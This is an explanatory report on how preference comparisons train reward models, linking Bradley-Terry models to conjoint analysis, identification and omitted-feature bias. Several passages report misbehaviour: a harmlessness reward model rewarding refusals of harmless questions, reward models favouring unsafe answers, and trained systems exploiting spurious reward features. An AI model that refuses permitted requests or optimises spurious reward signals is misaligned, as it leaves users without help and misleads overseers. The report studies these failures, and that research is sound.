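# Designing comparison pairs so reward models can tell which features drove a preference

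## Reward models, preference comparisons and conjoint analysis

A reward model is a program that assigns numerical scores to an AI system's responses and is meant to score a response higher if people would like it better. To build one, developers have annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick one, then use a training procedure to find scores that fit many thousands of these picks. They use the scores to further train the language model that writes the responses. Conjoint analysis is an older method from marketing research that estimates how much each feature of a product contributes to people's choices. Both methods use the same statistical model of choice. Conjoint analysts decide in advance which features will differ between the options, whereas developers of reward models have often compared whatever responses their language models happened to write.

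An annotator compares two answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" One reads "Probably Sydney." The other reads "The capital is Canberra. The government chose the site in 1908, between Sydney and Melbourne, and Parliament moved there in 1927." The annotator picks the second, which is correct, more confident and longer, so it is hard to tell which feature drove the choice. The annotator may have checked the facts, trusted the confident tone, or preferred the longer answer.

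*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes a similar real pair from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of responses from 21 language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, who held the office, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. It was the more hedged of the two, which is weak evidence against the idea that a confident tone decided the preference. But it was also both longer and correct, so the pair can't separate the effects of length and correctness.

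### From choices to a reward

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard pipeline that Liu and colleagues describe, developers start with a language model that can already predict text and train it on demonstration responses written by people. Demonstrations are expensive, and for properties such as politeness or tone, nobody can write down the one correct response. Comparing two responses is much easier than writing an ideal one, so annotators choose between responses and developers train the reward model on their choices. Developers often build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its final output layer with one that outputs a single number.

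After that the reward model stands in for the annotators. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the price of moving away. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model that moves far enough can reach responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

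Best-of-n reranking is a simpler way to use the same scores. The language model writes n responses, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studies this method alongside RLHF. Developers also use reward models to filter data and automate evaluation, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). In all these uses, the reward model scores responses that no annotator has seen.

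### The Bradley-Terry model and the logit

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, so the reward difference is the log-odds that A wins. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training maximises the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs, which makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the model.

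The formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so a score of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt. The model also implies that preferences are transitive, so someone who tends to pick A over B and B over C should tend to pick A over C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists both properties as assumptions of the model and notes that real preferences violate both. Conjoint analysts accept much the same approximations.

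Now suppose that the reward is linear, a weighted sum of the response's features. Let x be the list of a response's feature values and β the list of feature weights, so that r = β·x. The reward difference between A and B becomes β·(x_A − x_B). Writing d for the difference vector x_A − x_B gives

log-odds that A beats B = β·d.

As Liu and colleagues point out, estimating β is then a logistic regression on feature differences. Each weight is how much its feature raises the log-odds of being chosen when the other features stay fixed.

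Economists derived this formula from random utility models, in which a person's utility for each option j has a systematic part, r_j, and a random part. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) covers the case where the random parts are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The probability of choosing option j is then e^(r_j) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the options. This is the multinomial logit, which *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) traces to the economist Daniel McFadden's 1974 work. With two options, the difference between the two Gumbel terms follows a logistic distribution, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the RLHF preference model "a binary logit model" for this reason.

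Both fields use the same equation, but x differs. In conjoint analysis, x contains a handful of named features, such as price. In a reward model, x is an internal representation computed by the network. It has 4,096 coordinates in the language model LLaMA 7B, and none of them is labeled with anything like "length" or "correct". Researchers therefore can't look up a weight to find how much length affects a reward model's score. They have to vary the length of responses, or find responses that differ in length, and compare the scores.

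### What conjoint analysis is

Green, Krieger and Wind (2001) write in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* that the method addresses why consumers choose one brand or supplier over another. This is hard to answer because options differ in several ways at once. One credit card has a lower fee and another has better insurance, and the analyst wants to know how much of one a buyer would give up for the other. Conjoint analysts describe each option by its attributes (called features in this report), each of which takes one of a few levels, and estimate a number called a partworth for each level. Partworths share a common scale, so an analyst can add them up to get the total appeal of any product that combines these levels, including products nobody sells yet.

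Green and colleagues describe a credit card study with 12 attributes, including an annual price of $0 to $100 and an airport limousine service. The attributes had 35 levels in total, which combine into 186,624 possible cards. The analysts chose 64 of these so that they could still estimate each level's effect separately from the others, and each respondent judged only eight. Forecasts from such studies can be decent. In 1992, a conjoint study of over 3,000 people predicted that 49% of drivers would use an electronic toll system in New York and New Jersey; seven years later, 44% did.

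Respondents in the credit-card study rated cards one at a time. The variant closest to reward modelling is choice-based conjoint, also called a stated choice experiment, in which people pick from a set of two or more options. Bliemer and Rose, in *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, illustrate it with a choice between two laptops that differ in processor, disk and price. They contrast such data with revealed preference data, which record what people did in situations no analyst arranged. Ordinary reward-model data fall between the two, because the annotator chooses on request, as in an experiment, but nobody planned how the options would differ.

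### Coding the example

The Australian question can serve as a small example, with three features of two levels each: length (short or long), tone (hedged or confident) and correctness (wrong or correct). For each feature, the first level has the value 0 and the second has the value 1. For a pair of responses A and B, each entry of d is A's value minus B's, so it is +1 if only A has the second level, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if they match. With the Canberra response as A, the pair has d = (+1, +1, +1). The South African pair, with the Ramaphosa answer as A, has d = (+1, −1, +1). Swapping A and B flips every sign. There are 27 possible difference vectors, including one that is all zeros. The information matrix, which summarizes how precisely a set of comparisons can estimate the weights together, depends on which of these vectors the data contain.

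Three imaginary annotators show what the coding is for. Their feature weights differ but add up to 1.8 in each case.

| What moves the annotator | Weights (length, tone, correctness) | Chance of picking a long, confident, correct response over a short, hedged, wrong one: d = (+1, +1, +1) | Chance of picking a short, hedged, correct response over a long, confident, wrong one: d = (−1, −1, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
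| Correctness only | (0, 0, 1.8) | 86% | 86% |
| Length only | (1.8, 0, 0) | 86% | 14% |
| All three equally | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 86% | 35% |

The three can't be told apart on pairs like the Australian one, however many choices they make. Their choices differ when the features no longer vary together, for instance when a pair sets correctness against length and tone, as in the last column.

### Three questions about one choice

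Someone who asks why the Canberra response won may want to know which features influenced the annotator, which features the reward model relies on after training on such choices, or which features should count.

Which feature drove an annotator's preference is a causal question. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) asks what would happen to the choice if someone intervened on one characteristic of a response, such as its conciseness. What people say matters to them is only a partial guide to the answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said was important to them with how they rated 29,347 responses. Participants gave factual and informative responses an average importance of 88.7 out of 100. The survey did not ask about length, yet length had the strongest association with ratings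 of the twelve features the study measured. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher out of 100, after adjustment for the other features and for which model wrote the response.

That is still an association. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual, so length may have swayed them by making responses seem more accurate, or it may have been a proxy for real content that the study's text measures missed. Participants who said an attribute mattered more to them did favour responses from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they did not reliably favour responses that scored higher on the researchers' text-based measure of it.

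A trained reward model can rely on different features from those that moved the annotators. If annotators cared only about correctness but the correct response was nearly always the longer one, a network that scores length would fit their choices almost as well as one that scores correctness. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a reward model for harmlessness gave high scores to refusals of harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model for the same objective, which had not been used in training the language models, penalised those refusals.

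Whether a feature ought to count is a matter of judgment. Even if a perfect experiment showed that a confident tone sways annotators, a developer might well decide that the reward model should ignore it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of a response, s is a feature that the preference data reward although it has no intrinsic tie to acceptability, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. Annotators' choices alone are not enough to determine what belongs in q, so somebody has to decide that, as well as whose preferences count when annotators disagree.

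### Why predicting choices is not enough

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that developers judge reward models mainly by accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, usually on pairs held out from training. High accuracy is worth having, but it does not answer any of the three questions. If the three annotators in the table above were reward models, they would all score the same on held-out pairs with d = (+1, +1, +1). Accuracy on those pairs would not show which model relies on correctness, or which resembles the annotators in anything beyond the choices they made. Nor does accuracy show which features ought to count, because it measures agreement with the annotators, including agreement with their mistakes.

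This matters more because reward models also score answers unlike those in the held-out set. Training pushes a language model toward whatever raises the score, including long, confident, wrong answers if the reward model relies on length and tone.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that rewards learned for simulated robots could predict preferences accurately while relying on the wrong features. They generated the preferences from a true reward they had written, so they knew what the learned rewards should depend on. With 52,326 comparisons per task, the learned rewards ranked 93% to 98% of test pairs correctly. They then trained robots on these rewards. In a feeding task, the learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between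 them. The two were correlated in the training data because the spoon nearly always came from in front. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the success rates were 1% and 97%. The learned rewards also gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones, so reinforcement learning was not at fault.

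For language models, nobody has the true reward to compare with, but researchers can compare reward models with each other. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Within each set of 25, the standard deviation of accuracy on held-out data was at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries or helpful dialogue responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Averaging several reward models helped only against errors they did not share. Language models trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats, because every reward model in the average scored those formats too highly.

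## When comparisons can separate the effects of features

Reward models that rank the same held-out pairs equally well can rely on different features, because many sets of pairs don't fully determine the feature weights. Whether a set can determine them depends on its difference vectors, which give the difference in each feature between the two items in a pair. If the reward is linear, an analyst can use the information matrix to check this before collecting any preferences.

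### The information matrix

With a linear reward, A beats B with probability p = σ(β·d). Let y be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 if the annotator picks B. The log-likelihood measures how well a set of weights β fits the choices. It is the sum over all pairs of

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to β is the sum of (y − p)d. Each pair therefore pulls the estimate only along its own difference vector, and pulls harder when the choice was more surprising. Differentiating a second time and reversing the sign gives the information matrix:

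M = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ.

d dᵀ is a square table with one row and one column per feature, whose entry in row j and column k is d_j × d_k. For the South African pair, with d = (+1, −1, +1), the diagonal entries are +1, the entries for length and correctness are +1, and the entries for tone and either of the other two features are −1. With many pairs, the inverse of M is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so its diagonal gives the approximate variance of each weight. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility*, derive this matrix for any fixed list of comparisons.

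The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the annotator is equally likely to pick either response. It falls to 0.12 when p is 86% and to 0.05 when p is 95%, so a nearly certain choice carries little information. Each d dᵀ also has rank one, so a single pair gives information about only one combination of weights, β·d.

A similar matrix applies to neural networks, even though they are not linear in a few named features. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) study language models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In place of d, they use a list of how much a pair's log-odds change as each model parameter changes. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained model falls short of the best achievable one, and both bounds depend on the choice of pairs only through the resulting matrix.

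### Full rank and aliased weights

Let v be some direction in which the weights could change. For example, v = (1, −1, 0) adds to the weight on length and takes the same amount away from tone. Then

vᵀMv = Σ p(1 − p)(v·d)².

No term in this sum can be negative, so the total is zero only if v·d = 0 in every pair. In that case, β and β + tv give the same choice probabilities on every pair for any t, and no amount of data of this kind can distinguish them. If no such direction exists, M has full rank and the weights are identified. Li and Xu prove that this rank condition is necessary and sufficient. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that choices give no direct information about directions at right angles to all the difference vectors. The uncertainty in the weights therefore depends on more than the number of comparisons.

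If every pair resembles the Australian one, every difference vector is (+1, +1, +1) or its reverse. All entries of M are then equal, so M has rank one. Moving weight from one feature to another changes no probability, which is why the three imaginary annotators, whose weights all add up to 1.8, looked identical on such pairs. Their weights are aliased, and only the sum is identified. Aliasing is partial if length and tone always vary together but correctness varies separately. The data then identify the weight on correctness and the sum of the weights on length and tone.

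Very little variety is enough to repair this in principle. Suppose that an analyst has three kinds of pairs and knows the log-odds for each:

- (+1, +1, +1) gives a = β_length + β_tone + β_correct
- (+1, −1, +1) gives b = β_length − β_tone + β_correct
- (−1, −1, +1) gives c = −β_length − β_tone + β_correct

Then β_tone = (a − b)/2, β_correct = (a + c)/2 and β_length = (b − c)/2. For the annotator who weighs all three features equally, the win rates would be 86%, 65% and 35%, which correspond to log-odds of 1.8, 0.6 and −0.6. Each formula then gives the correct weight, 0.6.

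The pairs need not have any responses in common. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, where each item has its own score, the comparisons must link all the items in one connected network, as *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains. Preference data for language models rarely meet this requirement, since annotators usually compare responses only with others to the same prompt. The requirement is weaker when scores depend on shared features. Li and Xu give an example with four products and two features. People compare a product that has neither feature with one that has both, and a product that has only the first feature with one that has only the second. The two comparisons have no products in common, but together they identify both features' weights.

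An estimation program often returns a full set of weights even when the data do not identify them. For instance, many programs add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. On Australian pairs alone, this penalty would give length, tone and correctness equal weights for all three annotators, including the one who cares only about correctness.

A Bayesian estimate also depends on its starting assumptions, though it can report the remaining uncertainty. Shen and colleagues infer how a user weighs different reward scores, including 29 in a task on summarising radiology reports. Ten comparisons can provide information about at most ten independent combinations of the 29 weights, so the estimate relies on the prior for the rest. In simulations across three tasks, the method's 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons. But those simulations used the same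 prior and choice model as the method, and nobody knows whether the prior is right for a real user.

### When the weights are identified but imprecise

Features in real data are rarely perfectly aliased. Usually they differ together in most pairs and separately in a few, so M has full rank but its inverse has large entries. More data of the same kind will eventually give precise weights, but this can take many more pairs.

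Suppose we have N = 1,000 pairs, all three features differ in every pair, and the order of the responses is random, so each entry of d is +1 or −1 equally often. Suppose also that the true weights are near zero, so p(1 − p) is about 1/4 for every pair. If the three differences are uncorrelated, the terms in each off-diagonal entry of M cancel out, and each diagonal entry is N/4. Each weight then has a variance of 4/N = 0.004 and a standard error of 0.063.

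Now let every two of the differences have correlation r. M becomes N/4 times a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and r everywhere else. Inverting it multiplies the variance of each weight by

(1 + r) / ((1 − r)(1 + 2r)).

At r = 0.9 this is 1.9/(0.1 × 2.8), or 6.8, and the standard error rises to 0.165. The same inverse also gives the precision of the sum of the weights and of the difference between any two weights.

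| Correlation r | Pairs, out of 1,000, in which one feature opposes the other two | Variance multiplier for one weight | Standard error of one weight | Standard error of the sum of all three | Standard error of the difference between two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.110 | 0.089 |
| 0.5 | 375 | 1.5 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.126 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 6.8 | 0.165 | 0.065 | 0.283 |
| 0.99 | 7 or 8 | 66.8 | 0.517 | 0.063 | 0.894 |
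| 1 | 0 | infinite | not identified | 0.063 | not identified |

The estimated sum of the weights gets more precise as the correlation between features rises, because more of the pairs measure it directly. The differences between weights, which attribution depends on, get less precise. This helps explain how a reward model can predict choices well on similar data while its individual weights are badly wrong.

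A weight of 0.2 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. With uncorrelated features, 1,000 pairs would usually be enough to distinguish this weight from zero, since the 95% interval is about ±0.12. At a correlation of 0.9, the interval widens to ±0.32, and narrowing it back to ±0.12 would take about 6,800 pairs. At a correlation of 1, no number of pairs could separate the features' effects.

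Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain the loss of precision geometrically, using two features and noiseless choices. If both features favour the same response, any positive weights predict the same winner. Only pairs in which the features favour different responses show how the annotator trades one feature against the other. When the feature differences between responses follow a bell-shaped joint distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at ρ = 0 but only 14% at ρ = 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the loss of accuracy in their experiments, where the correlation was never perfect, as a statistical difficulty and not a failure of identification.

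Small samples can cause another problem even when M has full rank. If the correct response wins all twenty pairs in a sample, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on correctness grows, so there is no finite best estimate. Statisticians call this separation. Li and Xu derive a design-dependent sample size above which a finite and unique estimate exists with high probability. A penalty also makes the estimate finite, but they point out that its size in the separated direction then depends mainly on the strength of the penalty.

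### What comparisons within a prompt cannot identify

Some effects cannot be estimated from pairs of responses to the same prompt, however many pairs an analyst collects. The simplest case is a feature that both responses always share. If every response in the data is in English, the language entry of d is zero in every pair, and so are the corresponding row and column of M. Annotators might care a great deal about language, but their choices would not show it. The same is true of a feature that varies between prompts but never between responses to the same prompt.

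Comparisons between two responses to the same prompt also cannot identify any part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone. That part adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels in the comparison, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states in a proposition. If an answer about Canberra scores 5 and a poem written for a different prompt scores 3, the scores therefore do not show that annotators would value the answer more than the poem.

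Features of the prompt can still matter by changing the weights on the response's features. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, summaries should be more concise than creative writing. This effect does not cancel, and comparisons can identify it if conciseness varies within both kinds of task.

One way to learn about the part of the reward that cancels when both responses share a prompt is to ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that reward models trained on such comparisons were better at picking good responses, as judged by a reference reward. The gain was largest when responses to the same prompt were very similar, which is also when their difference vectors are close to zero. However, it is less clear what a preference means when the responses do different things, such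 as a good poem and a correct fact about Canberra.

The overall scale of the weights is also a convention. Li and Xu note that multiplying all the weights and the amount of noise in the choices by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged. Analysts usually fix the noise at 1. An annotator whose estimated weights are twice as large as another's may care twice as much about the features or may choose more consistently.

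*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies a related ambiguity. In its model, the log-odds of a choice are a default tendency plus the product of the reward gap and the annotator's attention. The choices identify only this total, so an inattentive annotator who sees a large gap can produce the same choices as an attentive one who sees a small gap. Low attention also makes each label less informative about the reward gap. The information falls with the square of attention, so near even odds, halving attention leaves about a quarter of it.

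### Features missing from the list

So far the list of features has been complete. Real lists never are, and leaving out a feature that matters to annotators changes the weights on the others. In ordinary linear regression the change has a simple form, which *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls omitted-variable bias. If β₁ is the weight on the listed feature and β₂ the weight on the missing one, the estimate tends towards

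β₁ + δβ₂,

where δ is the slope from regressing the missing feature on the listed one. The listed feature takes some of the credit, or blame, for the missing feature in proportion to how closely the two vary together.

The same thing happens in logistic regression. Suppose that an annotator cares only about correctness, with a weight of 1.8, and that an analyst records only length. The longer response is correct in 95% of pairs, a correlation of 0.9. The longer response then wins 82% of the time, and the estimated weight on length tends to 1.53, although its true weight is zero. The information matrix is 1×1 and has full rank, so it doesn't reveal this bias. Collecting more pairs reduces the standard error but not the bias.

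Logistic regression has a second problem that linear regression does not. Mood shows in *Logistic Regression* that leaving out a feature shrinks the other features' weights towards zero, even when the missing feature is uncorrelated with them. The model treats the variation in choices caused by the missing feature as noise. Because the model fixes the scale of the noise at 1, it can only account for the extra noise by shrinking the weights.

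Suppose the weights are 0.6 on length and 1.8 on correctness, both features differ in every pair, and the two differences are uncorrelated. The longer response wins 92% of the time when it is also correct and 23% of the time when it is not, or 57% overall. An analyst who recorded only length would estimate its weight at 0.30, half the true value. In the simulations in Cramer's *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (2005), the estimate of a true weight of 1.00 averaged 0.66 when the model omitted an uncorrelated variable of equal importance.

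Cramer also found that the average effect on the probability of the outcome hardly changed, at 0.129 with or without the omitted variable. The same is true in the example. Making the correct response the longer one raises its chance of winning from 77% to 92%, a gain of 15 percentage points. With length alone on the list, the longer response wins 57% of pairs and the shorter one 43%, also a gap of about 15 points. So the smaller weight is a fair summary of average choices, but it understates how much length moves the log-odds in any particular pair.

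Randomising the features does not prevent this shrinkage. *Making apples from oranges*, a paper on medical statistics, points out that odds ratios change in this way even in an ideal randomised trial of any size. Randomisation does break the correlation between listed and missing features, so the weight on length no longer includes part of the effect of correctness. Mood adds that when the missing features are unrelated to the listed ones, the signs and relative sizes of the weights within a model remain usable. An analyst who has randomised length and tone can therefore say which matters more. It is riskier to compare the weight on length between two studies that recorded different features.

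### Causal conditions for preference data

A feature weight is a parameter of a model, so saying that length caused an annotator to choose a response also requires assumptions about how the pairs reached the annotators. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state such assumptions in terms of potential outcomes, which statisticians use to reason about treatments. Here the treatment is a prompt x with two responses y and y′, and the potential outcome L(x; y, y′) is the choice a given annotator would make if shown them. Every annotator has a potential outcome for every possible prompt and pair of responses, but the data contain only the choices for the few pairs the annotator saw.

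**Consistency** requires the recorded choice to be the annotator's potential outcome for the texts assigned. This would fail if, for example, the interface cut off the end of a long response, because the dataset would then pair the choice with a response the annotator had not read in full.

**Unconfoundedness** requires an annotator's potential choices to be independent of which texts the annotator gets. This often fails when people write their own prompts. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to score medical answers with jargon higher for everyone. Randomly assigning prompts to people solves the problem. Otherwise, analysts have to record the relevant facts about each user and adjust for them. Controlling the features of the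 two responses is not enough, because even an experiment that varied only jargon would still measure the taste of the experts who asked the questions.

**Positivity.** Every prompt and pair of responses must have some chance of appearing in the data.

Under these three assumptions the paper's first proposition says that

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is the share of annotators who would choose y if everyone saw this prompt and these responses. The right side is the share who chose y among those who saw them. Unconfoundedness makes the annotators who saw the pair representative, positivity ensures that some annotators saw it, and consistency links their recorded choices to their potential choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, applying the inverse of σ to this share gives the reward difference between the two responses.

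Positivity over texts is not much use as a guide to data collection, since there are far too many possible texts for each to appear. The paper therefore replaces it with two assumptions about features.

**Latent sufficiency** is the assumption that a set of features captures everything about the prompt and the response that affects the reward. Two responses to the same prompt with the same feature values must then have the same reward, however different their wording. A missing feature breaks this assumption. If the only features were length, tone and correctness, the assumption would require annotators not to care whether the Canberra response mentions the year 1908 or some other true fact.

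**Latent positivity** requires that every combination of the prompt's features with the features of both responses have some chance of appearing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that complete answers usually need some elaboration, so answers that are both complete and concise are rare.

The second proposition is that, given consistency, unconfoundedness and these two assumptions, the average choice for a pair of texts equals the average observed choice among pairs with the same features. An analyst can therefore make predictions about responses that no annotator has seen. The analyst can also find the causal effect of one feature by comparing responses that differ in that feature but match in all the others, then averaging the results over the values of the other features. This effect is also an average over annotators, so it can hide groups with opposite preferences.

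Latent positivity requires much more variety than the rank condition because it does not assume a linear reward. Three features with two levels each give eight kinds of response and 64 ordered combinations for a pair, and all 64 must be possible for every kind of prompt. With ten such features, there are over a million combinations. The rank condition needs only three suitable difference vectors for three features, or ten for ten. An analyst who assumes that each feature adds the same amount regardless of the others can predict choices for combinations that never appear, but the predictions will be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

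The propositions also take the features as given, whereas a reward model has to learn its own features from the text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the model may learn a feature that merely accompanies what annotators care about, or miss one that they do care about.

### Identification under weaker conditions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. The linear model needs weaker conditions, and data from several sources offer another way to relax them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) considers several environments, such as different datasets, in which the irrelevant features behave differently while the relation between the relevant features and the reward stays the same. Under its result, the relevant features are identified up to an invertible transformation. A model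 could then recover the information in those features, but perhaps in a mixed form that does not assign separate weights to correctness and tone.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) uses differences between annotators instead. Its result requires that every annotator's reward depend on all the legitimate features and that no illegitimate feature influence every annotator. The features that influence every annotator are then the legitimate ones. This could work well for removing personal quirks, but a bias that everyone shares would count as legitimate. Length may be such a bias, given how strongly it was associated with ratings among the PRISM participants.

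## What passively collected pairs can show

Many reward models learn from passive pairs, in which nobody controlled how the two responses differ. These pairs are easy to collect in large numbers and can show which features preferred responses tend to have. They are weaker evidence of which features caused the preference, because responses that differ in one feature tend to differ in others too.

### Why features move together

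Features in passively collected pairs often vary together, partly because every language model has its own habits. Suppose one model usually writes long, confident, correct answers, while another writes short, hedged answers that are more often wrong. Most pairs with one answer from each will have a difference vector of (+1, +1, +1) for length, confidence and correctness, or its reverse, so the choices mainly show which model people prefer. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models using votes from users who compare two models' answers and choose the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking.

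Taking both responses from the same model avoids this, but the responses may be so alike that most entries of the difference vector are zero. Developers can raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, but this doesn't let them control which features will differ.

The prompt also affects which features occur together. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, questions about work tend to get formal answers, so data may contain few informal ones. Unconfoundedness can also fail when users write their own prompts, as it did for the medical experts who liked jargon. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 7,960 PRISM conversations, using an automatic classifier to measure properties such as respect, compassion and toxicity. Models tended to echo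 the tone of the prompt, and toxicity in the prompt was the strongest predictor of toxicity in the response. Users who wrote more toxic prompts also rated toxic responses higher than other users did.

When features are closely correlated, analysts may have to give up on separating them. Kyrychenko and colleagues measured reasoning and nuance separately, but multiplied them into a single variable because the two were so closely correlated. This variable was the strongest predictor of high ratings, but the result doesn't show whether people valued the reasoning, the nuance or both.

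### Measurable and expressed preferences

Analysts can identify how responses differ before anyone chooses between them. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "measurable preferences" for the features that vary between the responses in a dataset. This excludes any feature that both responses always share, like English in the earlier example. Features that predict which response annotators chose are called "expressed preferences".

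Their method finds both in three steps:

1. A text-embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features. It learns 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature and a negative value means that B does, much like an entry in the difference vector.
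2. A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes in words what distinguishes the responses. Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the annotators' choices, with the difference in word count held fixed.

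The first two steps do not use the annotators' choices, so a developer could run them before paying annotators. If an important feature hardly varies, the developer could then collect different responses.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the preference data for the Tulu 3 models, and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the responses they saw varied in different ways. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 models at high temperature, and varied mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses under an instruction to make the values in them diverse. Those responses were similar in style but differed in content,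 such as whether they discussed the environment or offered practical steps. The way developers generate responses can therefore determine which preferences they can measure.

To see how much of the annotators' behaviour the features capture, the researchers compared them with a reward model trained on the same choices. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random pair that A won higher than a random pair that B won, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over five of the datasets, the features reached 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features recovered on average 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, which is a lot for about four active features per pair. The share was 93% on Chatbot Arena and 77% on PRISM but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Part of the shortfall may come from ignoring the prompt. In a separate test on HH-RLHF with the full embeddings, letting the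 effect of a response's features depend on the prompt raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

Movva and colleagues warn that although the features predict people's choices, they cannot be sure the features causally affect them, and that a model can learn a feature whether or not it is causal. They also left correctness out of the analysis by removing questions with objectively correct answers, which would have included the Australian question. They did so because correctness may dominate choices on these questions and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

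In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. When the researchers read the responses, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Relevance was not one of the measured features, so the estimate for sustainability included the effect of irrelevance. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these pairs might penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

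Passively collected pairs can sometimes separate two related features. Chatbot Arena users disliked responses that refused a request (a 31-point drop in predicted win rate) and responses that avoided sexual content (a 14-point drop). Refusals could have explained the second drop. Movva and colleagues tested this by controlling for refusals and, separately, by removing every pair that contained an explicit refusal, 8.8% of the data. The effect of avoiding sexual content remained in both tests. They could check this because many pairs differed in sexual content without a refusal in either response.

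Differences between datasets are harder to interpret. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. These datasets have different annotators, prompts and writers, with people writing the Reddit responses and models writing the others. Any of these differences could explain the reversal.

Movva and colleagues also took the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed the labels so that the refusals won, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores stayed within the original model's margin of error. Because the researchers changed the labels themselves, this is good evidence that training on the original labels for those pairs had made the reward model favour unsafe answers, but it does not show what users had liked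 about those answers.

### What correlated features do to a reward model

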